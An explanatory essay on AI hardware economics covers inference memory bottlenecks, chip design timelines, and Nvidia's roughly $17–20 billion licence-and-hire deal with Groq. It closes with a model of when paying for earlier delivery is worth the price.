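# Race dynamics and the value of time in AI hardware competition

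## AI chips, how long they take to develop, and who competes for them

Race dynamics occur when competitors speed up or accept more risk because others may arrive first. They can affect prices in the market for AI chips, where companies sometimes pay billions of dollars for technology they could develop themselves, reasoning that having it sooner is worth more than the money. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, did something similar in December 2025, when it licensed the technology of the start-up Groq and hired most of its team.

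An AI accelerator is a chip for running the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common kind. Accelerators are used for both training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. *Nvidia's Groq bet* (Goldman, 2025) describes inference as the point where a model stops being a sunk cost and begins to earn revenue. The article also quotes Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, as saying that inference accounted for more than 40% of AI-related revenue.

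### Why memory limits the speed of an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they answer a request in two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It uses each weight it fetches from memory for many tokens, so the speed of its arithmetic limits how fast prefill runs. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The chip must fetch weights from memory again for every new token, and it does very little arithmetic with them. *FengHuang* (2025) finds that, with the Chinese model Qwen3, decode needs roughly 100 times as much data per calculation as prefill.

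A rough calculation shows how this affects speed. DeepSeek R1, another Chinese model, has 670 gigabytes of weights, plus about one gigabyte of stored intermediate results for each user with a long conversation, according to *BOOST* (2026). Nvidia's current Rubin chip has eight stacks of memory. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists the maximum speed of such a stack as 2,048 gigabytes per second. Eight Rubin chips together could therefore read about 131,000 gigabytes per second, enough to read all of R1's weights once in about five milliseconds. If every token needed every weight, no user could receive more than about 195 tokens per second, however fast the chips did the arithmetic. The actual limit for R1 is higher because each token uses only some of the weights. Operators also serve many users from the same pass,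 which lowers the cost of each answer but does not deliver it sooner.

The stacks in this example are high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of layers of ordinary memory chips mounted beside the processor. Because HBM is off-chip, the weights have to be moved to the processor. HBM holds a lot of data, up to 64 gigabytes per stack, but its speed has grown more slowly than that of processors. Ma and Patterson report that one measure of arithmetic speed on Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory speed rose 17-fold. HBM's price per gigabyte also rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025.

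Static random-access memory (SRAM) sits on the processor. The processor can reach it much faster than external memory, but SRAM takes up room on the chip and holds far less. Most accelerators use it as a scratchpad. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) explains that the chip fetches data from external memory in chunks and keeps it in SRAM while working on it, but still has to reload the large weight matrices for each token.

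Groq and another start-up, Cerebras, tried to avoid this problem by filling their chips with SRAM instead of using HBM. Groq calls its chip a language processing unit, or LPU. IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* says the design speeds up inference and avoids the HBM shortage, but limits the size of model that the chips can serve efficiently. Ma and Patterson, who work for Google, a rival chip designer, write that language models "soon overwhelmed on-chip SRAM capacity" and that both start-ups later had to add external memory. GPUs and LPUs have roughly opposite weaknesses, so a company that makes one has a reason to want the other.

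### How long a chip takes

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), a guide to chip design from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the process into thirteen stages, many of which overlap. The best-documented recent example of this process is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. OpenAI designed it for inference, and the chip company Broadcom turned the design into a form that a factory could make.

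OpenAI (2026) says its chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, the point at which designers send the finished layout to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months, from the hiring of the team in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. The longer count is the relevant one for a company that has no chip team. Both are fast compared with the one and a half to two years that the technology site Tom's Hardware gives as the usual time for designing a custom chip from scratch. *Defying Moore*, an article in the journal *Communications of the ACM*, gives about 18 months as typical, from the first detailed code to working with the finished silicon.

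| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and design | Engineers choose the chip's main blocks, write its logic as code, check the code and turn it into a layout | 9 months (OpenAI) to 24 months (Tom's Hardware) |
| Tape-out to test silicon | The factory makes the masks, which are stencils for printing circuits, and the first wafers | 2 to 3 months (Wong and colleagues); about 6 for Jalapeño |
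| Test silicon | Engineers look for faults and often order a corrected version | 3 months before Jalapeño's first published results; a corrected version adds months |
| Production | Wafers go through thousands of processing steps, and output rises gradually | 3 to 4 months per wafer (Wong and colleagues); about a year for Jalapeño's output to build up |
| Software | Programmers write drivers and adapt each model to the chip | Begins months before test silicon; 2 months for OpenAI to adapt three models with published weights that were not in its original plan for the chip |
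| Installation | Operators put the chips into data centres and connect the power | No standard time; power is often the slowest part |

A chip that works in testing still needs a lot of time before it enters service. In August 2026 OpenAI had impressive measurements from its Jalapeño chip, but *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) listed production qualification and further software work as still to do. The company planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output only towards the end of 2027, about three and a half years after the first hiring. An established maker moves faster through the later steps. Nvidia completed the tape-out of Rubin in October 2025 and was starting to ship systems ten months later.

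Spending more can shorten parts of this process. Wong and colleagues write that in most modern designs of this kind, engineers create only 20 to 30% of the logic from scratch and reuse or license the rest. Broadcom reuses logic across its customers' designs. A company can also rent extra computers for simulation in the weeks before tape-out, and buy emulators, machines that imitate the unfinished chip, so that programmers can start before the chip is made. AI now helps too, and OpenAI partly credits its own models for its nine-month schedule.

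Adding staff speeds up chip design less than one might expect. Checking the design takes up to 70% of the effort on some projects, and the last tenth of the tests can take weeks because it requires people who know where such designs tend to fail, and they are scarce. Wong and colleagues say that designing a chip on the scale of AMD's latest accelerator is "not a matter of hiring more engineers or buying more verification servers". If they are right, a company in a hurry gains more by paying for finished design blocks or an experienced team than by adding staff to an existing department.

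Extra money saves less time after tape-out. Factories sell priority places, known as hot lots, that bring the first wafers forward by several weeks. A serious fault adds months whatever the budget, and the new set of masks costs tens of millions of dollars. Companies can also pay to reserve capacity. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a securities filing. Reserving capacity moves a buyer up the queue but doesn't shorten the three or four months a wafer spends in the factory.

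The chips then need electricity, and Shan and colleagues report that grid connections repeatedly take longer than either the hardware or the buildings. Some operators avoid the wait by paying for gas turbines on site, as Elon Musk's company xAI has done. Where power is the bottleneck and an operator cannot install turbines, a chip that arrives three months early may sit in a warehouse for three months.

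### Who sells, who designs and who buys

Jon Peddie Research (2026) counted 154 suppliers of AI processors in October 2026, including suppliers of chips for phones, cars and robots, but large data centres depend on far fewer. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares five suppliers by the computing power they shipped in the last quarter of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's older H100 chip. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

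| Supplier | H100 equivalents, fourth quarter of 2025 | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

These are estimates. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the same unit, and its *AI Chip Sales* warns that the unit reflects specifications on paper, which can differ from real performance. Most of Epoch's ranges span a factor of about two. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. That may reflect a small loss of share since 2025 or only a different way of counting. Nvidia's sales still grew, with the company reporting data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its third fiscal quarter, 110% more than a year earlier.

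Nvidia and AMD sell finished accelerators. Broadcom turns its customers' designs into chips that a factory can produce, as it did for OpenAI and does for Google. Start-ups such as Cerebras and d-Matrix sell specialised inference chips.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design their own accelerators. IBM's *The great AI chip rush* attributes this trend to scarcity, since a company with its own chip is less exposed to shortages and to competitors. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) also cites lower costs and less dependence on Nvidia. Results vary, and a large budget and several years of work do not guarantee a competitive chip. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, Google's chips, called TPUs, had given it more AI computing power than any other company. In 2026 Google began selling them to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic. Meta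 and Microsoft started well before OpenAI, yet Shan and colleagues say their programmes have made little progress.

The companies that design their own chips are also the biggest buyers of other companies' chips. Epoch AI calculates that the hyperscalers with the largest cloud and data centre businesses (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In Nvidia's third fiscal quarter, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of its data centre revenue. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds and from industrial and enterprise customers.

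Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, sees a strategic dilemma for Nvidia in this split. The hyperscalers are building replacements for Nvidia's chips, while the smaller clouds and the AI developers build none but need Nvidia's help with financing. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is an exception among the AI developers, although OpenAI says it will keep deploying Nvidia's accelerators widely. Nvidia therefore sells more than half of its data centre products to companies that want to rely on them less. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reports that AMD and other smaller rivals were already winning customers over before Huang resigned in November 2026.

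### Build, buy, or license and hire

A company that wants a chip technology can build it, going through every step in the table above, or buy a company that already has it and gain that company's staff, products and customers too. For example, the American chipmaker Microchip acquired the AI chip company Hailo in 2026. Large purchases can fall through, as Nvidia's attempt to buy the British chip designer Arm did.

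The remaining route is a licence-and-hire deal, or reverse acquihire, in which the buyer licenses a company's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. In an ordinary acquihire, the buyer takes over a whole company mainly to get its employees. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay about $650 million to use the models of Inflection, an AI start-up, and to hire most of its staff, including the founders. IEEE ComSoc places Meta's 2025 deal with the data company Scale AI in the same category, though Meta bought a 49% stake for about $14.3 billion and hired the chief executive. Groq, like Inflection, continued as a separate company after its founder left, and its licence to Nvidia is non-exclusive, so Groq may license the same technology to others.

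An acquisition or a licence can spare the buyer much of the work before tape-out if the design is finished and fits the buyer's own systems. It does not shorten the time needed to make wafers or get a grid connection.

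## What Nvidia bought from Groq, for how much and how quickly

Investors valued Groq at $6.9 billion in September 2025, about two and a half times its value in mid-2024. Its annual revenue was close to $100 million around the time of the Nvidia deal three months later, according to Liu's Forbes article *We Almost Didn't Do It* (2026). Groq had first projected revenue of $2 billion for 2025, then cut the projection to $500 million.

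Groq started in 2016 to make inference very fast, before many customers wanted that. In 2023 it took in $3 million and lost $88 million. By 2025 its main business was in Saudi Arabia, where it sold chips cheaply to Aramco Digital, part of the state oil company. Aramco paid for the data centre and the two companies split the revenue. Jonathan Ross, Groq's co-founder and chief executive, said publicly that the partnership had brought in $1.5 billion of revenue. A former employee told Liu that the figure was the cumulative value of the services the partners were going to build.

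Groq's second-generation chip was also late. All the Groq chips that customers had ever used were from the first generation.

### Two accounts of the negotiations

According to Ross, the deal grew out of an attempt to buy chips. Around the start of December 2025, he pitched Jensen Huang on making the two companies' chips work together. He compared GPUs to 18-wheel trucks and LPUs to delivery vans, and argued that a delivery network needs both. He also wanted Nvidia's permission to buy about 100,000 of its Blackwell chips, an order probably worth billions of dollars and far more than Groq's revenue could cover. Huang questioned him on the technical details. Three days later Huang called back and said, as Ross remembers it, "We should probably move really fast." Nvidia announced the deal three weeks after that, on 24 December. Ross had doubts and says that Groq's president, Sunny Madra, talked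 him into the deal.

Huang decided that Nvidia should build the combined system itself instead of taking the order. The order would have earned Nvidia billions from the GPUs, but Groq would have built and sold the system.

Huang described a much slower process in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). He said Nvidia had been thinking for two or three years about splitting inference between different kinds of chip. In March 2025 Nvidia announced Dynamo, software that divides inference among many processors. It began working with Groq perhaps six months before the deal. OpenAI announced an arrangement with Groq's competitor Cerebras in January 2026, but Huang said he hadn't known about it and that it would have changed nothing.

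If Ross is right, Nvidia went from a sales pitch to its largest deal ever in less than four weeks. That leaves little time to examine a technology or negotiate the price, and a buyer would accept those risks only if it expected to lose a lot by waiting or thought someone else might make a deal first. Huang's account implies less haste, because Nvidia would already have known the technology and only the contract would have been quick.

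Both accounts could be true, since companies often study a partner for months and then negotiate in a hurry. But if Nvidia and Groq had been working on a combined system since the summer, it is odd that Ross still had to pitch the idea in December. The earlier work may have been limited, or Huang may have exaggerated it. He had been asked how Nvidia could ship a product so soon after the deal, and describing a long preparation was reassuring. Ross may have exaggerated too, as he had already described the Saudi partnership generously.

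Huang's version also raises the question of why Nvidia didn't start its own low-latency chip in 2023 or 2024, when it began thinking about split inference. Part of the reason may be that it didn't see enough demand. The interviewer pointed out that a year earlier Huang had presented Nvidia's GPUs as good enough for every kind of inference, from the cheapest to the fastest. Huang replied that GPUs still covered the whole range better than any other system, but that coding agents had made very fast answers much more valuable. An engineer costs more than a chip, so a company loses money when its engineers wait for a chip to finish. He said he would "absolutely pay" for a version of Anthropic's Claude Code that worked ten times faster.

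### What the $20 billion consisted of

Most news reports give the price as $20 billion, but the figure in Nvidia's accounts is about $17 billion. According to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales*, which summarises the company's annual filing, Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4.0 billion, payable within a year.

The second payment includes imputed interest. Money due in a year is worth a little less than money today, and accountants treat the difference as interest on a loan from the seller. NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report, shows the debt at $3,921 million in January and $3,957 million in April, an increase consistent with interest. Without the interest, the price comes to about $16.9 billion, which matches the $14.4 billion of goodwill and $2.5 billion of developed technology that Nvidia recorded in return.

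The missing $3 billion is probably stock for the Groq employees who moved to Nvidia. Liu reports an estimate that $3 billion was set aside for them, with a large share likely to go to Ross. US accounting rules treat stock that employees must stay to earn as pay for future work, so Nvidia leaves it out of the purchase price and records it as an expense over the following years.

| Part of the price | Amount | Source of the figure |
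|---|---|---|
| Cash at closing | $13.0 billion | Nvidia's annual filing |
| Payment due within a year, with interest | $4.0 billion | Nvidia's annual filing |
| Stock for employees who moved | About $3 billion | Estimate in Liu |
| Total | About $20 billion | Sum of the above |

The figures add up neatly, but the staff figure is only an estimate and can't be checked against Nvidia's accounts. The quarterly report gives a total of $20.8 billion for stock compensation that Nvidia's employees had yet to earn, without a separate figure for the people from Groq.

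Goodwill is what remains of a purchase price after subtracting the fair value of everything the buyer can identify separately, such as patents and finished designs. US accounting rules don't treat a trained workforce as a separate asset, so the value of Groq's engineers falls under goodwill. Goodwill also includes any gains Nvidia expected from combining the two companies' designs.

Goodwill made up 85% of the recorded price and existing technology only 15%. This fits Huang's explanation that Nvidia wanted the team and would develop Groq's architecture further. It would fit a payment for speed equally well, because an accountant can't list eight or twelve saved months as a separate asset, so their value would be recorded as goodwill. The benefit of keeping Groq's engineers away from a competitor would be recorded there too. The goodwill figure is therefore a rough upper limit on the time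 premium, the part of a price that a buyer pays for having something earlier, but the accounts can't show how large that premium was.

Nvidia recorded goodwill from the deal, which US accounting rules allow only when a company acquires a business. Its accountants therefore treated the deal as the purchase of a business, although Nvidia described it to investors as "a non-exclusive licensing agreement". Groq kept its cloud service, which runs on Groq's own chips. Huang said Nvidia didn't want the service.

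This structure was expensive for the sellers. Liu estimates that the US government will collect more than $6 billion in tax, because such a licence fee is taxable twice. He also estimates that Ross would have kept much more from an ordinary sale of shares or assets. Ross still stood to receive about $950 million in cash after tax. Nvidia got the team and the technology and at first avoided the antitrust problems of a merger, but an antitrust inquiry and a shareholder suit followed.

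The price was very high by most ordinary measures. Even the lower figure of $17 billion was about 170 times Groq's annual revenue and two and a half times investors' September valuation of the whole company, including the cloud service, which Nvidia did not buy. But Nvidia could afford it, since it made a net profit of $120.1 billion in the fiscal year of the deal, and $17 billion was about seven weeks' profit.

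### How the two chips share the work

Nvidia uses Groq's chips alongside its GPUs, and the two kinds of chip work together on every token. A language model has many layers, often several dozen, and each token passes through all of them. In a typical layer, the attention part compares the current token with stored results from everything earlier in the conversation, and the feed-forward part then multiplies the outcome by a large set of fixed weights.

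In NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of his keynote speech on 16 March 2026, Huang explained which chip does what. Put in order, the process is as follows:

1. Nvidia's Rubin GPUs read the whole prompt (the prefill phase) and store the intermediate results in their memory.
2. To produce a new token, the GPUs calculate the attention part of a layer and send the result to the LPUs.
3. The LPUs calculate the feed-forward part and send their result back to the GPUs for the next layer.
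4. The last layer yields the new token, and the chips start again for the one after it.

The division follows from the amount of memory on each chip. The stored results are different for every user and grow with the length of the conversation, so they need a lot of room. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, while an LPU has only 500 megabytes of very fast SRAM. The feed-forward weights are the same for every user and don't change while the model is running, so operators can load them into the LPUs once and leave them there. This avoids the slow reads from external memory that limit a GPU during decode.

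The drawback is that data has to travel between the chips constantly. In a model with 60 layers, producing 1,000 tokens per second one after another takes 60,000 round trips per second, which leaves less than 17 microseconds for each, including the calculations. Nvidia connects the chips through Ethernet, the standard networking technology, in a special mode that Huang said cuts the delay by about half. The predictability of LPUs also helps. Groq's software works out in advance when each piece of data will arrive and each calculation will happen, so the chip makes no scheduling decisions as it runs.

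Large models also need many LPUs. Nvidia's rack, the Groq 3 LPX, holds up to 256 of them, with 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total. Huang gave the example of a model with a trillion weights, all of which would have to fit on the LPUs. At one byte per weight, that would take 2,000 LPUs, or about eight full racks, in addition to the GPUs.

### Which customers should not buy it

For many customers, adding Groq isn't worth the expense, and Huang said so. In the keynote he advised operators to buy only Vera Rubin, the GPU system, if their work is mostly high-throughput, meaning that they want as many tokens as possible from their equipment and don't much mind how fast each user gets them. He gave Stratechery the example of a company with two-thirds of its users on a free tier and one-third paying. Adding Groq would cost such a company a lot and use some of its power, and most of its users would bring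 in no extra money. Data centres have limited electricity, so every LPU rack takes the place of GPUs that could serve other people.

He recommended LPUs for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell coding agents to businesses and could charge more for faster ones. He suggested that even these companies add LPUs to only about 25% of a data centre. He said GPUs alone handle speeds of around 400 tokens per second per user well but lack the memory bandwidth to reach 1,000. His claim of a 35-fold improvement from adding Groq applies to the most expensive tier of service.

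This is useful advice from someone trying to sell the product, and it limits what Nvidia could expect from the deal. Nvidia bought an addition to its main product, one that its then chief executive considered unnecessary for a large part of the market. The case for paying $17 billion or more depends on whether customers who want the fastest service are willing to pay much higher prices.

### From announcement to first customer

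Huang announced the Groq 3 LPX less than twelve weeks after the deal. It uses Groq's third-generation chip, the LP30, which he said was already in volume production at Samsung.

The chip must have been largely finished when Nvidia signed the deal. Test silicon takes two or three months after tape-out, so there was no time between Christmas and mid-March to design a chip, test it and begin making it in quantity. Huang may have used "volume production" loosely, but even the first wafers would have required a finished design by about the end of December. Ross told Liu that Groq skipped its delayed second-generation chip because adapting it to Nvidia's systems would have taken as long as starting fresh with the third, presumably referring to integration rather than chip design. If so, Nvidia avoided nearly the whole design stage for its first LPU and only had to build racks, write software and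 connect the chips to its own.

Having Samsung make the LPUs also helped, because the chips don't compete with Nvidia's GPUs for the same factory capacity. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the GPUs, according to *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理“低延迟”大战升温* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

In March Huang expected to ship the product in the second half of the year, probably in the third quarter. Ross promised "Nvidia-scale" production and said it wasn't a pilot. Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, couldn't confirm any orders at that point but said there was a lot of interest.

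Nvidia announced full production of the Groq 3 LPX on 24 August, exactly eight months after the deal, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* on the technology site SiliconANGLE. Nvidia listed it again among the achievements in its quarterly results. Eight months is very fast for a new kind of AI system, but it took about 14 months counting from the summer of 2025, when Huang says work with Groq began.

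| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About June 2025 | Nvidia begins working with Groq, according to Huang |
| About the start of December 2025 | Ross asks to buy 100,000 GPUs, and Huang calls back three days later |
| 24 December 2025 | Nvidia announces the deal |
| 16 March 2026 | Huang presents the Groq 3 LPX, with the chip already in production |
| 24 August 2026 | Nvidia announces full production and names Nebius as the first customer |
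| Late 2026 | Nebius plans to put its racks into service |

Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing power, was the first customer to commit to the product. Harris said in August that its racks would go live later in the year, alongside Vera Rubin systems. Nebius seems not to have been publicly confirmed since then as having received the racks or switched them on. Full production in August fits Huang's schedule, but it shows only that Nvidia could make the product. It is still unclear how many customers want it at the price, and one named buyer five months after the launch is a slow start by Nvidia's standards.

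The best independent evidence of performance is a test by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which the Groq 3 LPX produced 3,400 tokens per second with Gemma 4 31B, an open model, and a context window of 100,000 tokens. Wheatley calls this a record. Nvidia says the system is four times more responsive than rival platforms on work where delays matter. OpenAI promises 750 tokens per second from its "Ultrafast" mode, which runs on Cerebras chips, according to 财联社. But OpenAI is running a different model for paying customers, so the difference in speed is weak evidence of which chip is better.

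The test supports Nvidia's claim that the combination is fast, but the model was small. Gemma's 31 billion weights take up 31 gigabytes at one byte each, or 62 gigabytes at two, and would fit comfortably in a single LPX rack. A trillion-weight model would spread over about eight racks, with more data passing between them, and Huang's best customers are likely to want to speed up large models. To judge profit, an operator would also need to know how many people a rack can serve at once and what each token costs, neither of which can be worked out from the figure of 3,400 tokens per second.

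Huang announced two successors to the LP30 in March. The LP35 will add a compact number format that Nvidia's GPUs already use, and he promised that it would be several times faster. The LP40 is due to accompany Feynman, the GPU generation after Rubin, and Huang said the Nvidia and Groq teams are building it together. The LP40 will therefore show what the engineers were worth to Nvidia better than the LP30 does, since Groq had probably designed most of the LP30 before they joined Nvidia.

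## How a month's lead is turned into a price

The Decoder's *Speed, supply chains, and strategy converge in Nvidia's $20 billion quasi-acquisition* notes that the Groq deal looks at first like an expensive purchase of technology that Nvidia could build itself. One defence of the price is that Nvidia was paying for time. That defence has four premises:

1. Each month of earlier sales is worth a great deal.
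2. An early lead lasts, so the first seller keeps earning more after rivals have caught up.
3. Buying the technology is faster than building it.
4. The price pays for these benefits.

A temporary lead can justify a purchase if each month is valuable enough, but the purchase must arrive sooner than an in-house product would. Otherwise, the buyer gains no extra months in which to sell.

### Who has made the argument

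The boldest claims about the value of a month concern data centres. In December 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that an AI cloud could earn $10 to 12 billion a year per gigawatt of capacity, and concluded that opening a 400-megawatt data centre six months early "is worth billions". At those rates, the six months would bring in $2.0 to 2.4 billion. In a later article, SemiAnalysis put the revenue from selling access to AI models at $100 billion per gigawatt a year, with gross margins above 90%, and called paying twice as much for faster deployment a "no-brainer". At that rate, the same six months would bring in $20 billion. Liu reports that in March 2026 Huang said GPUs combined with Groq's chips could earn $300 billion per gigawatt a year.

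These figures differ partly because they describe different businesses. An AI cloud rents out chips, while a developer like Anthropic sells the answers its models produce, which are worth more. In both cases the money goes to Nvidia's customers. Nvidia sells each chip once and gets a share of the later revenue only by charging more for the chip.

Lockwood (2026) objects in *GTC 2026 recap* that revenue per gigawatt ignores the cost of the data centre, which Lockwood puts at about $10 billion per gigawatt. Huang told Stratechery that the cost is $50 to 60 billion per gigawatt, including the computing equipment. But the operator has to pay for the data centre whether it opens early or late, so opening early adds only the interest on spending the money sooner. Opening 400 megawatts six months early would add about $1.1 billion in interest, assuming a rate of 10% a year on spending of $20 to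 24 billion. That is around half of the extra revenue in SemiAnalysis's first estimate and about a twentieth in its second. The value of a month to an operator therefore depends mostly on how much customers will pay for tokens.

Writers on the Groq deal have mostly defended one premise at a time. In Fierce Network's *Here’s why Nvidia is dropping $20B on Groq’s AI tech*, the analyst Pierre Ferragu argues that Nvidia mainly wanted Groq's compiler, the software that schedules the chip's work. He thinks Nvidia would probably have needed "many years" to rebuild that expertise. *Nvidia Finally Admits Why It Shelled Out $20 Billion For Groq* (2026), from the trade publication The Next Platform, says that Nvidia had to act quickly because Groq was about to win customers for fast inference. It adds that a full acquisition might have taken a year or two, so a licence saved time even compared with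 buying the company.

The Decoder suggests that Groq, left alone, might have become a standard choice for fast inference. That suggestion assumes that an early lead lasts. Other analysts think Nvidia was paying for more than time. Stacy Rasgon of the brokerage Bernstein, whose note IEEE ComSoc reprints, saw Nvidia using its balance sheet to "maintain dominance in key areas". None of these writers estimates how much extra profit the deal would need to bring in, though this is fairly easy to work out.

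### The decision rule

A company should buy a technology that it could develop itself if:

**(extra profit per month × months gained) + lasting lead + denial value > price − development cost saved**

| Term | What it includes | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit per month | Gross profit, meaning sales minus the cost of making the product, on sales the company would not otherwise have made | Sales moved from its own other products |
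| Months gained | The time between the date the purchase delivers a product and the date in-house development would have delivered it | Months the company could have saved more cheaply by speeding up its own project |
| Lasting lead | Profit from arriving first that continues after rivals have caught up technically | Profit already counted in the months gained |
| Denial value | What the buyer gains because the technology or team does not go to a rival or become one | Profit from selling the product itself |
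| Price | Everything the buyer pays for the deal | Pay that the same engineers would have cost on an in-house project |
| Development cost saved | Spending on an in-house project that the buyer avoids | The cost of fitting the purchased technology into its own systems |

The first term is hard to estimate because it depends on what would have happened to sales after a late launch. If LPUs stop selling on the same date whether they launch on time or 24 months late, perhaps because a new kind of chip replaces them, Nvidia loses 24 months of sales by launching late. Sales would build up equally slowly after either launch, so the lost months are the last ones, when sales may be highest.

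But if customers would buy the same total number of LPUs and only start later, an early launch would only bring the profit forward. At an interest rate of 10%, receiving the profit two years sooner adds about 17% of its value. The LPU business would have to make about $98 billion in profit for this gain to reach $17 billion. The argument for paying for speed is much stronger when a product has a limited time to sell, which is probably true of AI chips, since Nvidia replaces its main GPU design every year or two.

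A more careful version of the rule also allows for interest and for the chance that the purchase fails:

**denial value + chance of success × (discounted early profit + lasting lead + development cost saved) > price**

Discounting reduces later profits to what they are worth on the day of the deal. At 10% a year, a dollar that arrives after one year is worth 91 cents, and one that arrives after two years is worth 83 cents. The chance of success applies to the development cost saved as well as to the profits, because a buyer whose purchase fails may have to develop the product after all. It doesn't apply to denial value, because Groq's engineers would not have been working for a competitor even if Nvidia had never managed to combine the two chips. A company that buys mainly to weaken a rival can therefore accept a higher risk of technical failure than one that buys to save time.

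### What Nvidia would have to earn

If the deal gave Nvidia its LPU 24 months sooner and brought no other benefit, Nvidia would need an extra $8.5 billion of gross profit a year to recover $17 billion. Its gross margin was 75.0% in the quarter of the deal, so it would need $11.3 billion of extra sales a year.

In February, NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2026, an annual rate of $272.5 billion. The extra sales would have added about 4% to that rate. By the quarter that ended on 25 October, revenue had grown to $115.8 billion, and the same sales would have added only 2.4% to the annual rate.

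The 24 months are an assumption. If the deal saved less time, Nvidia would have to earn the money back faster:

| Months gained | Extra gross profit needed, per year | Extra sales needed, per year | Share of Nvidia's revenue at the time of the deal | Share in the quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $8.5 billion | $11.3 billion | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 12 | $17.0 billion | $22.7 billion | 8.3% | 4.9% |
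| 6 | $34.0 billion | $45.3 billion | 16.6% | 9.8% |

Total sales are $22.7 billion in every row, but the time available to make them shrinks. A modest addition to Nvidia's product range would be enough if the company had two years. With only six months, the LPU would have to become one of the largest businesses in the chip industry almost immediately.

Interest and risk raise these amounts moderately. If sales begin eight months after the payment and the interest rate is 10%, the annual sales needed to break even with 24 months gained rise from $11.3 billion to $13.3 billion. Adding a one-in-five chance of complete failure raises the figure to about $16.7 billion, or 6% of Nvidia's revenue at the time of the deal.

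Savings on development reduce the extra gross profit needed. Nvidia values Groq's existing technology at $2.5 billion in its accounts. If developing a substitute would have cost that much, the net price falls to $14.5 billion, and the extra gross profit needed, before interest and risk, falls from $8.5 billion a year to about $7.3 billion. Counting the roughly $3 billion of stock for Groq's employees as part of the price would instead raise the $8.5 billion to $10 billion.

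Tax makes little difference because it reduces the cost and the benefit by similar proportions. Liu estimates that Nvidia will gain about $3 billion from tax deductions on the deal, close to 18% of $17 billion, and Nvidia expected to pay tax at 17 to 19% on its profits in the following year.

Nvidia can sell a new product quickly, but the Groq 3 LPX may not reach the $11.3 billion a year it needs to break even. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The Groq system would have to sell only slightly more than that over two years. However, Vera Rubin is Nvidia's main product and replaces a design that almost every large customer already used, while the Groq 3 LPX is an optional extra that Huang advised many customers not to buy.

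His advice that the others use LPUs for about 25% of a data centre gives another way to check the figure. If one data centre in ten followed this advice, and LPU racks cost roughly as much as the GPU racks they replaced, LPUs would make up 2.5% of Nvidia's data centre sales, or about $10.8 billion a year at the October rate. That is very close to break-even. One in ten doesn't seem too optimistic an assumption for a product aimed at the largest AI developers, but it is hard to check because Nvidia seems not to have published separate sales figures for the LPX.

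The market for expensive, fast answers may also be new. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it "has only recently emerged", and that Nvidia had simulated very different kinds of chip and found them worse. If he is right, a month's lead in LPUs was worth very little in 2023 and perhaps a billion dollars in 2026. In that case, Nvidia could reasonably have declined to build LPUs at first and later paid a lot to get them quickly.

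### Sales that Nvidia would have made anyway

These figures count only extra sales. If a customer spends $100 million on LPUs that it would otherwise have spent on Nvidia's GPUs, Nvidia gains nothing from having the LPUs early. If half of LPU sales replace GPU sales at the same margin, Nvidia would have to sell $22.7 billion of LPUs a year to earn the same extra profit. If four-fifths do, the figure is about $57 billion. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a company that already dominates a market has less to gain from a new product than an outsider, because part of the new profit replaces its own old profit.

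How many GPUs the LPUs replace depends on what is scarce. A customer short of electricity has to give up some GPUs to make room for LPUs, but one that has spare power and is waiting for GPUs can add LPUs without giving anything up. Nvidia also loses nothing if it sells the unwanted GPUs to the next customer in the queue. Making more LPUs doesn't take factory capacity or HBM away from Nvidia's GPUs either.

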